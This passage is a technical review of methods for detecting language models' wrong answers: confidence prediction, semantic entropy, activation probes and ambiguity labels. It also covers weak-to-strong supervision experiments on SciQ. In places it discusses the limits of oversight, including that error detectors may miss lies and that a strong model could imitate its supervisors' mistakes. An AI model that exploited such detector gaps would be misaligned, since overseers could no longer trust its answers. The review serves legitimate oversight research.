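*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) defines honesty as reporting what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. A model that has learned something false and repeats it is therefore honest but wrong. TriviaQA's answer key records only what is true, so a detector trained on it finds mistakes and may be no use for finding lies.

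### Asking a model how likely it is to be right

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. Their tests included TriviaQA and LAMBADA, and their largest model had 52 billion parameters.

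Without solved examples, the models' confidence was usually close to 50% and of little use. With 20 examples it was much more useful, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped on the short-answer tests.

A second method predicts, before the model answers a question, whether it will get it right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question and marked them. They then added a small output to the model and trained the whole model, including this output, to predict each question's share of correct answers.

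Such predictions can be good in two ways. They are calibrated if, for example, the model is right on about 70% of the questions where it gives a confidence of 70%. They discriminate well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

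The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The Brier score covers both qualities:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how well the largest model's predictions carried over from TriviaQA to LAMBADA. The last two columns are for training on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming together.

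| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on all four | Brier score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

A model trained only on trivia gave low confidence to nearly every LAMBADA passage, so its Brier score there was much worse than if it had always given 50%. Training it on LAMBADA as well fixed the problem. A method that works on TriviaQA therefore needs new testing, and probably new training examples, before anyone relies on it for another task.

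The predictions did change sensibly when the prompt included documents, although the training had included none. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the confidence from 18% to 78%.

A model might succeed at this task just by recognizing hard questions. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using the TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average confidence was five to seven points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but not much.

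They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model A predicted model B's results with an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.872 when B predicted its own. The two models predicted A's results equally well (0.863). The method therefore probably picks up mostly how hard a question is for models of this kind. That is still useful for deciding which answers to check, but it is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests.

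These were base models. A model trained further on human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but one adjustment to its probabilities largely fixed this on three tests.

### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that has learned the answer should keep giving it, while a guess may change each time. Comparing the exact words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Wensum" and "the River Wensum" are the same answer.

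Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If *p* is the share of the probability in each group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p × log p

Suppose a model answers the question about Norwich's river ten times, with "Wensum" four times, "the River Wensum" three times, "Yare" twice and "Thames" once. If each answer counts equally, the three distinct meanings have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80 (using natural logarithms). Treating the two forms of "Wensum" as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.28. If all ten answers meant the same, it would be zero.

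*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting wrong answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Shared wording among samples | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.73 |

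Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, works moderately well on TriviaQA but is barely better than comparing the wording. The answers are so short that those with the same meaning often share most of their words. Grouping by meaning makes a bigger difference on GSM8K, where a solution can take many forms. TriviaQA is therefore a poor test of how much grouping by meaning helps.

The method misses any mistake that the model makes consistently, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero. It can also raise false alarms, because correct answers can vary. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, object to treating varied answers as a sign that a question is ambiguous. A model may answer Rome, Italy or Europe when asked where the Colosseum is, and all three are correct. Its answers may also vary when it is asked for the capital of Georgia, but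 that question is ambiguous, since Tbilisi is correct for the country and Atlanta for the US state.

Semantic entropy would be high in both cases. "Rome" implies "Italy" but not the reverse, so the two answers go into separate groups. Lee and colleagues propose calling a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that conflict under a single reading. They object to using variety to detect ambiguity, but their objection also applies to detecting errors, because a model's varied answers can all be correct.

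### Reading correctness from activations

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. It takes less computation to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the answer is right.

Probes often do well on the test they were trained on and badly elsewhere, possibly because they learn shortcuts. If a model's correct TriviaQA answers tend to be shorter, for example, a probe can score well by measuring length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions and marked them right or wrong by approximate string matching. They then added the word "True" to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and "False" to the rest. The probe had to predict whether the added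 word was appropriate, which it could not do from the answer or the added word alone.

They then tested the probes, without further training, on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, and on questions from HaluEval, a hallucination test. The table gives AUROC, with the result for an ordinary right-or-wrong probe in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.65) | 0.65 (0.54) |
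| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.68 (0.64) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.68 (0.61) | 0.57 (0.59) |

The new probes did better than the ordinary ones in five of the six transfers, and every result was above chance. The effect is modest, though. A score of 0.57 means that a right answer outranks a wrong one only 57% of the time.

It is less clear why the new probes transfer better. Bhandari and colleagues point out that the two kinds of probe also read the activations at different points in the text. The balancing also does not rule out every shortcut. A flexible probe could learn that "True" is appropriate after short answers and "False" after long ones, which would beat guessing without any information about the facts. The researchers mention this possibility but do not rule it out.

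Results on TriviaQA also poorly predicted which probe would transfer. For Qwen, the simplest of four probes scored lowest on the TriviaQA validation questions (0.54) but highest on PopQA (0.67). For Gemma, a probe limited to the 64 main directions in the activations kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA.

### Marking errors and requests for clarification

In probe research, marking errors become training labels, so the probe learns to predict the marking program's mistakes along with the model's. In a reported score, the same errors only shift the percentage.

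They also limit how good a detector can look. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and the marking program rejects a tenth of those answers, as string matching did in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The program then labels 37% of the answers wrong, of which 7 points are really correct. Even a detector that always recognized the truth would score only

(30 ÷ 37) × 1 + (7 ÷ 37) × 0.5 ≈ 0.91

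because it can do no better than chance at separating correct answers that the program accepted from correct answers that it rejected. The approximate matching in the probe study may reject fewer answers, but the researchers don't report how many.

Some replies are neither right nor wrong, such as a request to clarify which of several people with the same name the question is about. Approximate matching marks these requests wrong, although they contain no false statement. They made up at most 1.35% of the replies on TriviaQA, but on PopQA the share was 4.0% for Gemma, 15.6% for Qwen and 21.7% for Llama. A probe's training data therefore includes almost none of them if it comes from TriviaQA.

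Bhandari and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the weaker results on PopQA. It can't be the main reason in every case, since Llama asked for clarification most often and its probe transferred best. A tester can settle the question by removing the requests for clarification and recalculating the AUROC.

Other studies use different rules for labeling answers as truthful. Deng and colleagues count an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, so a detector can get credit on their data for recognizing a refusal. AUROC figures from studies with different labeling rules are not comparable, even when the studies all use TriviaQA.

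### Whether activations add anything

Critics argue that much of a probe's success comes from information available without the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with predictions from features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that a model's activations must contain its own decision to refuse, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world.

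*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found some evidence that activations carry information beyond what is in a model's outputs. It added activations to a predictor that already used the outputs. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the predictor's AUROC was already close to the maximum without activations, the gains were below 0.005. All four gains were statistically significant. But a probe's AUROC on TriviaQA doesn't show how much extra information the activations carry unless the study also reports the AUROC of a predictor that uses only the question and the answer.

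A probe also transfers poorly to other models. When Deng and colleagues trained a detector on one model's raw activations and tested it on another's, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. Measuring relations between activations instead raised AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.67. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

### Whether ambiguity labels help predict errors

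A model may be uncertain because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has several good answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether separating the two cases makes errors easier to predict. They calculated six measures of uncertainty from one main answer and ten sampled answers, and trained a small network to predict errors from these measures. They then replaced it with two networks, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. In one version, they used the ambiguity labels to choose the network for each question. In another, a program estimated how likely each question was to be ambiguous and weighted the two networks accordingly.

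The table shows prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA. The ratio measures how well a method picks the answers to discard. Discarding at random scores 0, and always discarding the wrong answers first scores 1.

| Uncertainty measure | Without ambiguity | With ambiguity labels | With estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
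| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Mutual information (how far earlier answers in the prompt sway the model) | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

Estimated ambiguity helped in every row, but the labels it was trained to reproduce helped only semantic entropy. The researchers suggest that a graded estimate is more informative than a yes-or-no label. A more likely explanation for the largest gains is that the estimate brings in other information about errors. When the predictor already had all six measures, the gain almost disappeared. (A different way of using the estimate, as a penalty on uncertain answers, raised that score to 0.813, while using the labels in the same way lowered it to 0.778.)

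The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful. Qwen3 14B got 75.9% of the clear questions right, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall. These figures are consistent only if about 48% of the questions were labeled ambiguous (0.52 × 75.9 + 0.48 × 67.5 = 71.9), and the other four models' scores imply nearly the same share. That is three times the 16% that the paper cites for TriviaQA. Unless the evaluation used a selected set of questions, the labeling program flagged far too many as ambiguous.

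The results are better on AmbigQA, where using human labels raised the ratio from 0.555 to 0.575 for all six measures and from 0.421 to 0.471 for semantic entropy. Knowing that a question is ambiguous seems to help a little, but measuring how much it helps on TriviaQA would require better labels. All these figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions.

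### SciQ and supervision by a weaker model

SciQ has a different role in oversight research, which is about how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't check. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed studying this by having a weak model, in place of people, supervise a strong one.

They first train a small model on correct answers, and it becomes the supervisor. The supervisor labels new questions, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trains on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. The main result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

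gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

A student recovers 0% if it copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

SciQ is one of the 22 language tests in this research. Each item becomes a yes-or-no task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results for a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters.

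| Student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 83.8% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 83.8% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 49.5% |

Both students did better than the model that taught them. This agrees with Burns and colleagues, who used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 and typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on their language tests.

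On SciQ, the recovered share is imprecise because the gap is so small. With 1,000 test questions, the student's score has a standard error of about one point, which is 16% of the gap for the 7B model. The same paper's method raised that model's recovered share from 56.5% to 66.1%, but its accuracy rose only from 87.3% to 87.9%, or six more correct answers.

A student can outperform its supervisor because it learned much of the science before this training began, so the labels mainly have to show it what the task is. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and that a training term rewarding confidence in the student's own predictions reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

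*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks for the explanation in what each model knows. If a student and a supervisor make different mistakes, the student can combine their knowledge and end up better than either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that their rate of agreement is not enough to predict this benefit.

It also matters that nobody consults the answer key during training, because people supervising a system they can't check wouldn't have one. EleutherAI decided when to stop training its students by checking them against the supervisor's labels. In OpenAI's experiments, choosing the stopping point with the correct answers instead of the weak labels raised the share recovered by ten percentage points.

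### What an easy science test says about harder oversight

Defenders of the method can point out that SciQ's answer key makes the experiment possible. Researchers can measure how far the student surpasses its supervisor, and can easily repeat the experiment with any pair of models. The results show that a strong model trained on flawed labels can outperform its supervisor.

But SciQ is an easy case, because its answers are textbook facts and a strong model has probably read many of them. Burns and colleagues note that if a future system worked out something no person has written down, that knowledge might be harder to bring out with weak labels. They also warn that such a system may have learned a lot about how people judge things, so it could imitate its supervisors' mistakes more easily than today's models do.

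Results on other tasks support this caution. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task much closer to real supervision, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the student got larger. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that the share fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. The two SciQ results above fit this pattern, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

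SciQ is therefore a good test of whether a new training method works at all. If a method fails to help a student recover textbook science, there is little reason to expect it to work on harder material. But success on SciQ is only weak evidence that a method will work on tasks people can't check. Researchers should at least repeat the experiment on tasks like predicting people's preferences, where the simple method recovers so little.
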